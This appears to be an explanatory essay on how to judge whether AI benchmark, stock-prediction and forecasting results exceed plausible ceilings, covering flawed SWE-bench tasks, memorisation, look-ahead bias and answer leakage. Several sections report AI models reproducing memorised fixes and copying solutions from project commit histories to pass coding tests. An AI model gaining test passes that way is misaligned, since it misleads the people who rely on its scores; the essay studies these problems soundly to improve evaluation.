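OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Readers could not tell this from the model's total score, which was 75.8% on the leaderboard in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the independent testing company Vals AI. One of the 31 tasks, from the web framework Django, has tests that need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", so the model was using information about what the project's developers did after the bug report.

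Then, in April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs. That is about 30 failures per run. Even if every one of those failures was on a flawed task, the model passed at least 51 of the 82. The score is more than ten points above the supposed ceiling, or about six standard errors, so luck in sampling can't explain it. Other companies' models soon did the same:

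| Model | Score | Tasks failed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 30 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |

The last three scores are from Vals AI's September 2026 leaderboard, on which 16 models scored above 83.6%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

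### Did the models remember the fixes?

The projects are public, so the models' training data may well include the original fixes, a problem called contamination. OpenAI checked for this by using GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix from little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed them. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized, so the results prove that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks but don't show how much this raised their scores.

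Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for a broader sign of memorization. They gave ten models only a bug report's text and the project's name, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed editing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other models did so for at least 60%. On bug reports from seven other popular Python projects, the best models got little more than half right.

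The difference remains when reports that mention the file are excluded, with o3 right 70% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 47% of the time on the other projects. The models also did worse on newer reports from the projects the benchmark uses.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found an even larger gap with a stricter measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every edited file for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 12% to 17% of tasks in comparable collections. Part of that gap probably arises because fixes that touch a single file, which are easier to name in full, seem to be more common in SWE-bench Verified. When the model had to name only at least one correct file, the figures were 73% for SWE-bench Verified and 34% to 43% for the other collections.

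Neither experiment shows that a model remembered the fix itself. A Django maintainer could also name the right file for many bugs without looking, and nearly half of the benchmark comes from Django. The reviewers who built SWE-bench Verified selected clearly written reports, which should make the file easier to guess. Liang and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test, in which models saw the code leading up to each changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. Some of those matches could have occurred without memorization, since many of the fixes are only a few lines long, but the result is hard to explain unless the model remembered some of the code.

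### Or were the tasks possible after all?

Someone who knows a project well can often guess what its developers would call a new function. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and a careful programmer repairing one bug in a SymPy function might notice the other two. This means that g in the ceiling formula is above zero. If the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82 flawed tasks, g would be 38% and the ceiling about 90%. Mythos Preview would have needed to guess right on at least 62% of the flawed tasks to reach 93.9%, and Claude Opus 5 on at least 82% to reach its own score. Those rates seem high for names and features that are missing from the report, though nobody has measured how well expert programmers would do.

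The audit may also have overcounted impossible tasks. Its category combined them with extremely difficult ones, and a task that was extremely difficult for o3 may not be for a model released a year later. The engineers examined only tasks on which o3 had been unreliable, and o3 may have solved some of these in a few of its 64 attempts.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, had estimated a much lower error rate. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems of the time could solve, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. That is 35%, compared with the 59.4% that OpenAI later found in its own selection of hard tasks. Extending the 35% to the other unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%.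 They settled on a range of 5% to 10%. Because they had judged strictly to get an upper limit, they said the answer could be closer to 5% if reviewers made more allowance for a project's conventions. In one task they called invalid, the bug report mentions a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes, which many programmers would have handled anyway.

An error rate of 5% to 10% gives a ceiling of 90% to 95%. Mythos Preview's 93.9% falls inside that range, so whether its score was suspicious depends on which audit is right. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the 5–10% estimate, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks. If even 5% of the benchmark, or 25 tasks, were invalid, it must have passed at least ten of them. An overly strict audit can therefore fully explain the latest scores only if Brand and Denain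 were too strict as well.

To measure directly how often honest solvers pass the flawed tasks, programmers who know the projects but have never seen these fixes could attempt all 82 under the same rules. Their results would leave little to attribute to memory if they passed 60% of the tasks, but a great deal if they passed only 10%.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic addressed memorisation when it published the 93.9% score. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the solution came from memory. Anthropic told the model to look for signs such as copied code where other approaches existed, and to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looked for comments copied from the original. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic dropped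 the task for all of them and recalculated the scores.

Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead before filtering was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. The company concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

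Anthropic also acknowledged signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original solution and reproduced its exact helper functions. When Anthropic put flagged tasks back in, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. It said this was consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models had not solved on their own.

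In *anthropic-error*, a programmer using the name kmdupr33 objected with a short simulation of 500 tasks. The older model solves 80% of them. The newer model solves the same tasks plus half of the rest, and its extra solutions get higher memorisation scores, as if it had cheated to find them. Without a filter, the newer model leads by ten points. With a filter threshold of 0.7, its expected lead is still more than nine points, even though all of it comes from cheating. Dropping a memorised task removes a success but also shortens the benchmark by one hard task, so the newer model's percentage hardly changes.

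Anthropic dropped each flagged task for every model, whereas the simulation filters each model by its own memorisation scores, so the older model keeps the hard tasks that the newer one memorised. Under Anthropic's rule, the older model's expected score in the simulation rises to about 85%, because the dropped tasks include many that it had failed, and the newer model's lead falls from 10 points to about 4.5. The real lead on SWE-bench Verified shrank by a much smaller share, which is some evidence that the real gain was not all memorisation. However, the simulated lead of 4.5 points remains only because the simulated detector misses some of the cheating, and it is unknown how often Anthropic's detector does the same.

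The screen tests only whether Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, which could be true even if the 93.9% score is inflated. A filter that removes 15% of SWE-bench Verified drops 75 tasks, so at least seven of the 82 flawed tasks remained, and possibly many more. Without a list of the dropped tasks, outsiders can't calculate the ceiling for the rest.

Problems that the model can't have memorised give better evidence of the improvement itself. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the end of its training data, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Google's, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Because the test covers mathematics rather than coding, it supports a large gain in ability but doesn't justify any particular score on SWE-bench Verified. The most likely explanation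 for Mythos Preview's score there is a mixture of a much stronger model, some remembered fixes, and some flawed tasks that a good programmer could pass.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks from a wider range of projects. It later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated overall that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

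The ceiling was higher than 70%, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and these tasks don't lower it. The agents gave lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Subtracting those tasks leaves between 23% and 25% that might be unpassable, for a ceiling of 75% to 77%. The top score of about 80% is still a few points higher, so the best model must have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or inadequate instructions. As with SWE-bench Verified, it could have done so from memory or by a good guess.

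A model could also have looked up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes). When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks internet access.

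Developers' own checks have been hard to use. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 with a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, it said in a footnote that some tasks showed signs of memorisation and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 remained when those tasks were excluded. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, the blogger ddxgz complained that the company had not named the flagged tasks or given the score without them.

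Outside auditors had found the faults in SWE-bench Pro early. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, described an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task is to let users register on a website without an email address, but its tests always supply one. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That gives a ceiling of 76% to 85%, so on this estimate the score of 80.3% may not have been above the ceiling.

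The post also describes a task with a wrong answer key. The task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, and involves an operator that should return "true" when a value is not in a list. Flipt's developers originally programmed it to do the opposite, and the benchmark's tests date from before they fixed the mistake. The tests check the value 3 against a list that doesn't contain it and expect "false", so a correct solution fails. If a model passes, that is a reason to read its code, though the model may only have copied the bug from the neighboring operator, as the original developers seem to have done.

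## Limits set by efficient markets on price prediction

Competition among traders sets the ceiling on how well share prices can be predicted, because traders act on public news until the expected gain is gone. Tomorrow's price changes therefore depend mostly on news that nobody has yet. A model that predicts them well from public information must be using something in that information that many professional traders missed.

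Competition can't remove every opportunity, though. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if prices already reflected everything, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it and prices would stop reflecting it. In their model, some traders pay a cost c to learn part of what determines a share's return, and the rest only watch the price. The price gives away some of what the informed traders know, but random changes in the supply of shares blur it. As more traders pay, the price gives away more and the advantage of paying shrinks, until both groups do equally well. At that point

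share of the information that the price hides = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance that the information explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. With ac = 0.01 and n = 0.1, the price fails to reflect about 20% of the information. If the cost of research, c, halves, that share falls to about 10%. There should therefore be least to gain from cheap information such as headlines. The model explains why the ceiling is soft, but it can't be used to locate the ceiling because nobody knows these quantities for a real market.

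### Converting accuracy into profit

One way to judge a claimed accuracy is to work out how rich it would make someone. Take a model that predicts each day whether a share will rise or fall, and a trader who bets the same amount on every prediction. Assume that daily returns above the risk-free rate are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the model is right with probability p whatever the size of the move. The average move is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The trader gains that amount with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p, so the average daily profit is (2p − 1) × 0.8σ. Dividing by the standard deviation of the profit, and multiplying by √252 because a year has about 252 trading days, gives

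annual Sharpe ratio = √252 × k / √(1 − k²), where k = (2p − 1)√(2/π)

| Daily accuracy | Annual Sharpe ratio before costs |
| --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 13 |

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, put the annual Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.374. A trader who correctly predicted whether a share would rise or fall on 51.5% of days would match that ratio. One who was right on 90% of days would have a losing month about once every 500 years. If the share's daily returns had a standard deviation of 1% and that trader reinvested the profits, $1,000 would grow on average to about $5,000 in a year and $9 billion in ten.

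The table's figures depend heavily on its assumptions. An accuracy of 55% on monthly moves gives a Sharpe ratio of only 0.28, because there are 12 bets a year instead of 252. A model that is right on 55% of days can still lose money if it gets the largest moves wrong, or earn much more than the table shows if it gets them right. Real returns also have more extreme days than a normal distribution, which makes the typical move smaller relative to σ and lowers the Sharpe ratio somewhat. If a share rises on 53% of days, a model that always predicts a rise is 53% accurate with no skill.

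The lower accuracies in the table are hard to distinguish from chance in small samples. Over 252 days the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about three percentage points, so a forecaster with no skill could score 55% in a year by luck. It takes about 400 days before 55% is two standard errors above guessing. Two weeks of new forecasts (ten trading days) would nearly settle a claim of 90%, because someone flipping a coin gets at least nine days out of ten right only about 1% of the time.

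The number of bets matters too. Richard Grinold's fundamental law of active management, a rule of thumb from 1989, is

information ratio ≈ correlation between forecasts and outcomes × √(independent bets per year)

The information ratio is like the Sharpe ratio, but it measures returns relative to a benchmark. For the daily forecaster, the correlation is k, which is 0.08 at 55% accuracy, so the information ratio is 0.08 × √252, the same 1.3 as before. With 100 independent shares, an accuracy of 50.5% would give a ratio of 1.3, and 55% would give almost 13. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 of them amount to far fewer than 100 independent bets. If the profits on any two bets had a correlation of 0.1, the ratio at 55% accuracy would be about 3.8. An accuracy that is unremarkable for one share can therefore be very suspicious across a whole market.

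### How much of a return is predictable

Academic studies of returns usually report R², the share of the variance that a forecast explains, and values that look tiny can be worth a lot. Campbell and Thompson calculated the benefit for an investor who weighs average return against variance. If S is the Sharpe ratio without the forecast, then with it

average squared Sharpe ratio = (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

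R² should therefore be compared with S², which was 1.2% in Campbell and Thompson's monthly data. One forecast, based on ten years of company earnings relative to share prices, had an R² of 0.43% when they tested it on later months. Using it would raise the investor's average return by about 36%, partly through taking more risk. A monthly R² of 5% would make the return more than five times as large. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe", though they accept higher values over longer periods because S² also grows with the period. The formula also agrees with the table above. When S is zero, an up-or-down forecast has an R² of k², so 55% daily accuracy corresponds to an R² of 0.64%.

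These limits apply to price changes, so a study can still get a high R² by predicting the price itself. If a share's price has a standard deviation of $10 over a year and typically moves $1 a day, repeating yesterday's price gives an R² of about 0.99.

Accuracy and R² also limit each other, so a reader can check whether a study's figures for the two are compatible. Zhang, in *A Nontrivial Upper Bound on the Out-of-Sample R^2 in Return Forecasting*, derives a bound on R² that is a quadratic function of accuracy. Even a forecaster who knew the size of every move, but predicted its direction with accuracy p, could not expect an R² above (2p − 1)², which is 1% at 55% accuracy. This again assumes accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the move.

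Asset-pricing theory offers another limit. Some predictability can survive competition because it is payment for risk. If investors are frightened in a recession, shares have to offer a higher expected return, and people can forecast this without having found free money. How much predictability survives depends on how strongly investors dislike risk. Huang and Zhou (2017), in *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability*, describe the limit that the economist Stephen Ross derived:

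R² ≤ γ² × variance of the market's return

The limit is about 20% if the risk aversion γ is 10, about the highest value economists consider plausible, and the monthly standard deviation is 4.5%. No known predictor of the US market consistently exceeds 5%, so the limit rarely rules out any result. Ross thought a γ of 5 was large enough, which would lower the limit to 5%.

Zhou (2010), in *How much stock return predictability can we expect*, tightened the limit, and Huang and Zhou tightened it again. They multiplied Ross's limit by a factor that depends on how closely returns move with the economic variables in a given theory. The factor is often below 0.1, so the limit often falls below 2%. Ordinary predictors exceeded it under all three of the leading theories they tested, even after allowing for market frictions such as trading costs. Huang and Zhou thought this was because the theories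 were missing important variables. An R² that exceeds only the tighter limit is therefore weak evidence against a study. A monthly R² of 25%, however, would contradict every theory in which investors are rational and have plausible risk aversion.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that true predictability may be far higher than any model has achieved, because models with many variables and little data lose accuracy by fitting noise. If L measures that loss, then

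true R² = (observed R² + L) / (1 + L)

An observed R² of −10% with an L of 50% would imply a true R² of 27%. A discussant's slides, *Limits To Machine Learning*, list estimates of at least 33% for one standard predictor and 67% for another, which they call striking. Even if these estimates are right, a model trained on the same short history would face the same loss of R², so they don't make a reported R² of 33% easier to believe.

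### Language models that have read the later news

In many studies, a language model predicts share price moves from old headlines, but its training data may include what happened next. This can cause look-ahead bias, a form of leakage in which a supposed forecast uses information from after the forecast date. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), a set of conference slides, gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak receiving a loan to make drug ingredients for Covid-19. A model predicted with complete confidence that the news would be good for the share price, which rose 318% the next day. The model may have inferred that the loan would help Kodak, or it may have recalled the surge, which was widely reported.

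Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, proved that once a model has seen an outcome in training, its answers alone can't show whether it forecast that outcome or recalled it. Knowing the outcome can also bias tasks that don't look like forecasting. For example, a model that knows about the 2008 crash may rate an optimistic 2007 article about housing as negative.

They also told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, to test whether the instruction would stop it from using what it remembered. It then predicted whether US economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. Only a handful of such quarters had passed, so the 40% is imprecise, but scores near 98% on a question with roughly even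 odds are hard to explain without memory.

Removing names and dates did not reliably work either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from the transcript of an earnings call with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It recognised every such call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts from anonymised headlines beat those from the originals, even for dates within the training period. Knowledge of the company seems to have interfered with the model's forecasts more than memory improved them.

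Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested recall by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Under the assumptions above, 75% accuracy on 20-day moves in one share gives a Sharpe ratio of only about 1.5. A model's memory of past prices can therefore inflate the results of a backtest (a simulation of trading on past data) without making them look impossible.

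Researchers have also tried to remove the bias from the model. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, adjusted the output of five small models to suppress memorized outcomes. The largest correction cut one model's average backtest return by 67%, while the three larger models' results for 2025 barely changed. The other approach is to train only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained this way with versions trained on later text as well, and finds that look-ahead inflates return prediction, though one weak model family, ChronoGPT, didn't show the effect.

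### Trading tests without the later news

An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to buy and sell. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) tested five published agents on GPT-4o over two half-year periods, one in 2021, before the model's training cutoff, and one in 2024, after it. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second, and their returns were 50% to 72% lower. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so the fall for any single agent could be luck. All five agents did worse in the second period, but they used the same model and traded in the same market, so their results are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

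The same researchers altered the news, prices and indicators shown to the agents, and found that 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The researchers attributed this to memory. A prediction might also stay the same because the altered detail didn't matter, so the comparison across the cutoff is better evidence.

Many of the original claims came from very small tests. The FinMem paper tested five shares over six months, and the TradingAgents paper tested three shares over three months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024 and avoids favouring survivors by including companies that later left the stock exchange. In a rerun on Tesla over the original six months, FinMem had a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 or 0.93, depending on the model, compared with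 the published 2.68. Over the two decades, with randomly chosen shares, FinMem scored −0.25 and another agent, FinAgent, scored 0.09, while holding the shares scored 0.32.

Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, the return left over after accounting for exposure to the market, even though the underlying models had probably been trained on text about much of the test period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models' memory was strongest for famous companies and recent years, which may explain why it helped less in a test covering two decades and less well-known companies.

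Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hid the names and dates of 300 large Chinese shares and gave the agents only prices and measures calculated from them, which are easier to disguise than a transcript. Ten models tried to identify the shares, and none got both the company (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) right more than 1.5% of the time. When one model could see the real codes, it called a share a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more, but it declined to trade on the same numbers without them. Ten agents then traded the disguised shares over the period January 2024 to April 2026. Exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained most of their returns. The returns from choosing shares were roughly zero for one agent and negative for the other nine.

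Wang's test, published in November 2026, gave the agents each headline only after the minute it was published. Many backtests instead match news to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. counts as known at the 4 p.m. close, and the simulated trader buys before the news is out. Wang tried a simple rule of buying a share after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. With news matched by date, the rule earned 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade. With correct times and trades at the next opening, it lost 6.7. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

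No agent had a significant alpha in 91 runs with six models, across a rising market, a falling one and a crash. Exposure to the market and investment styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

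These results don't rule out modest skill. The 95% range for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, so a year of trading is enough to refute a claimed ratio of 13 but not to distinguish a ratio of 1 from zero. The six models were also small or mid-sized, and the largest models of late 2026 might do better.

Live trading can't expose a model to future data, but it is slow. Wang notes that LiveTradeBench, one of several live trials, lasted 50 days, and nobody can repeat those days with a newer model. Over 50 days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so a good ranking in a live trial this short is also weak evidence of skill. Options are no easier for the agents to trade. *LiveOption* (2026), an options-trading benchmark, reports negative typical returns in every task.

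### Costs, capacity and speed

Market efficiency limits profits after costs, so real predictability can persist where trading is expensive. With a daily standard deviation of 1%, a forecaster who is right on 55% of days earns about eight basis points a day before costs. If the forecast changes direction at random, the trader reverses the position on half of the days, and each reversal requires trading twice the position's value. If trading costs five basis points of the value traded, costs average five basis points a day, and the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.3 to about 0.5. At eight basis points, the same forecasts earn no profit on average.

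Order size also limits profits, because a large order pushes the price against the trader. In Wang's simulation, this cost is the share's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. For a share with 2% volatility, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs 20 basis points, and an order a hundred times smaller costs 2 basis points. A small investor could therefore profit from a signal that is useless to a large fund, and competition might not eliminate that signal.

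Some real signals predict prices only briefly. In the 2026 prices, Wang found no measurable gain left an hour after a headline appeared. A firm that trades within seconds could legitimately profit from news that is worthless by the next morning's opening. Before calling a profit impossible, an investigator should check when the information arrived and when the trade took place.

A high Sharpe ratio doesn't always come from forecasting. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues showed in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002) that traders can raise the ratio by using options in strategies that earn small, regular profits but occasionally suffer large losses. If a trading record includes none of those losses, it can look like accurate prediction.

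Better data can also make a result credible when public news alone could not. A firm that buys card-spending records may know a retailer's sales before the retailer announces them, and its profit is what Grossman and Stiglitz described as the reward for research. Reported returns can be real, like the Medallion fund's very high ones, or invented, like Bernard Madoff's, so their size alone is not enough to distinguish an honest advantage from fraud.

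## Limits set by betting odds on forecasting events and games

Competition among bettors pushes odds towards the true chances of events, much as competition among traders removes predictable moves in share prices. Odds are easier to turn into a ceiling than share prices because they already imply probabilities. On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Bookmakers' odds include a profit margin, which must be removed to get the probabilities. If a $1 bet returns $1.60 on the favourite and $2.40 on the underdog, the implied chances are 1/1.60 = 62.5% and 1/2.40 = 41.7%. These add up to 104.2%, and dividing each by that total gives 60% and 40%.

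Odds are well calibrated if outcomes priced at 60% happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other price. If they also reflect everything a forecaster could know, the prices p can serve as the true probabilities in the Bayes error formula, and the best expected accuracy is the average of max(p, 1 − p). The prices also set a limit for the Brier score:

best Brier score = average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of q for an event with probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p.

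When betting odds give the favorite a 60% chance of winning, the best expected accuracy is 60% and the best expected Brier score is 0.24. Over 100 such games, the standard error of the accuracy is 4.9 percentage points, so 70 correct picks is about two standard errors above 60%. An ideal forecaster would do that well about once in 40 tries. An accuracy of 80% over 500 games is about nine standard errors above 60%, which is too far for luck to explain.

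Odds can be well calibrated without containing all the available information. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 80% in half of these games and 40% in the other half. Favourites still win 60% overall, so the odds are perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart will be right 70% of the time. At the bookmaker's odds above, that forecaster would profit by an average of 36% per bet. The ceiling therefore depends on other bettors having already found and removed such opportunities. It also doesn't apply to someone who knows that a match is fixed.

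### How much of sport is luck

The ceiling can also be estimated from league tables. Weissbock (2014), in *Forecasting Success in the National Hockey League*, argued that every sport has an upper limit on prediction accuracy and estimated the NHL's at about 62%.

The method is to simulate leagues in which a share c of the games are coin flips and the stronger team always wins the rest. Over 82 games, pure coin-flipping gives the teams' win percentages a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Pure skill spreads them evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. The researcher tries many values of c and keeps the one whose spread best matches the real league. Someone who always picks the stronger team will win all the skill games and half of the coin flips, so

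ceiling = (1 − c) + c/2

For the NHL, c is about 0.76, which gives the 62%. For American football's NFL it is about 0.525, which gives 74%.

In *Luck is Hard to Beat*, Aoki and colleagues (2017) similarly measured how far the final results of each of 198 sports leagues were from those of a perfectly balanced competition. The Conversation's *Why luck plays such a big role in hockey* compares five American team sports and finds the most luck in hockey.

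A measure of luck in the standings doesn't set a ceiling on how well single games can be predicted, though. If win percentages have a standard deviation of nine points over 82 games, luck accounts for about 38% of their variance. If the same teams played 820 games, luck's share would fall to about 6%, but each game would be just as hard to predict.

Weissbock's limit is also less firm than it seems, because season records don't show how a team's strength changes from one night to the next. If a league's teams were equally good and each rested its best players in half of its games, every team would win about half the time. The simulation would then put the ceiling near 50% accuracy, but anyone who read the line-ups could do better.

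Hockey models compete over small differences in accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether a later model has passed 62%. In *Predicting NHL Game Outcomes*, Crowhurst (2023) collected 6,807 games for an amateur model meant only to match other public ones. In *Better than coin flips?*, justinjjlee illustrates the value of extra information with a rise in accuracy from 60% to 61%. Accuracy measured over a 1,312-game season has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a model that scored 64% in one season would not clearly have passed the limit. It would need to sustain 64% for about five seasons. An accuracy of 80% over a season would be a warning sign even if the true ceiling were several points above 62%.

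Simple models may already be close to what is possible in some fields. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film revenues. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks the remaining error may be mostly irreducible. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, put the odds against that view at about 70–30. A small gap between two methods could also mean that both lack the same information.

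### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

Elections and wars have no league tables, so researchers usually compare AI forecasts of world events with people's forecasts. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that gives a probability for any question a user enters. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. The version posted on LessWrong, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, left out the word "superhuman" when introducing the bot but kept the argument that a bot matching crowds is superhuman because crowds mostly are.

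Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*, disputed this and three similar claims. They worked for FutureSearch, a company with its own AI forecaster, and declared the conflict of interest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), they found similar problems with all four claims, including possible contamination that some of the teams had missed. The post also describes a basic error by FiveThirtyNine, which treated a question about whether Joe Biden would be president the following year as one about his age, although he had already dropped out of the race.

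That error counts against the bot's judgement but doesn't show that its test scores were wrong. The case for leakage is that the developers tested the bot on past events and tried to keep later information away from the model, which is difficult.

### How answers get into tests on past events

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how tests of a model's forecasting can fail. One problem is the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A model that knows the date of the test can deduce this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another.

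Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset made this way included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that beforehand. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

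Search engines also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only pages from before October of that year, when the prize was announced. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Pages can change without their listed dates changing. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

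Phan and colleagues filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Such a filter misses some leaks and can also make the test too easy. An article updated later may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome, so filtering it out removes a misleading clue that a real forecaster would have seen.

The look-ahead bias found in stock studies is also a problem here, and a model's official training cutoff does not guarantee against it. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, and it responded that it had no information on when Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They noted that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

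A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. Many test questions come from prediction sites, and the crowd's forecasts may be in the model's training data or search results. A model can also rank first by gambling on one outcome that affects many questions. For example, if many questions depend on who wins a close election, a system that assumes one winner will get excellent scores about half of the time.

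Paleka and colleagues had no proof that these faults had inflated the published claims, but small leaks can change the result of a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a test on past questions in which the system AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for expert humans. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Leaked answers would account for the difference in scores if they had turned average scores into perfect ones on 3% of the questions. The developers also ran a live test against market prices, but said that its 64 markets were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

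### AI against experts and markets on live questions

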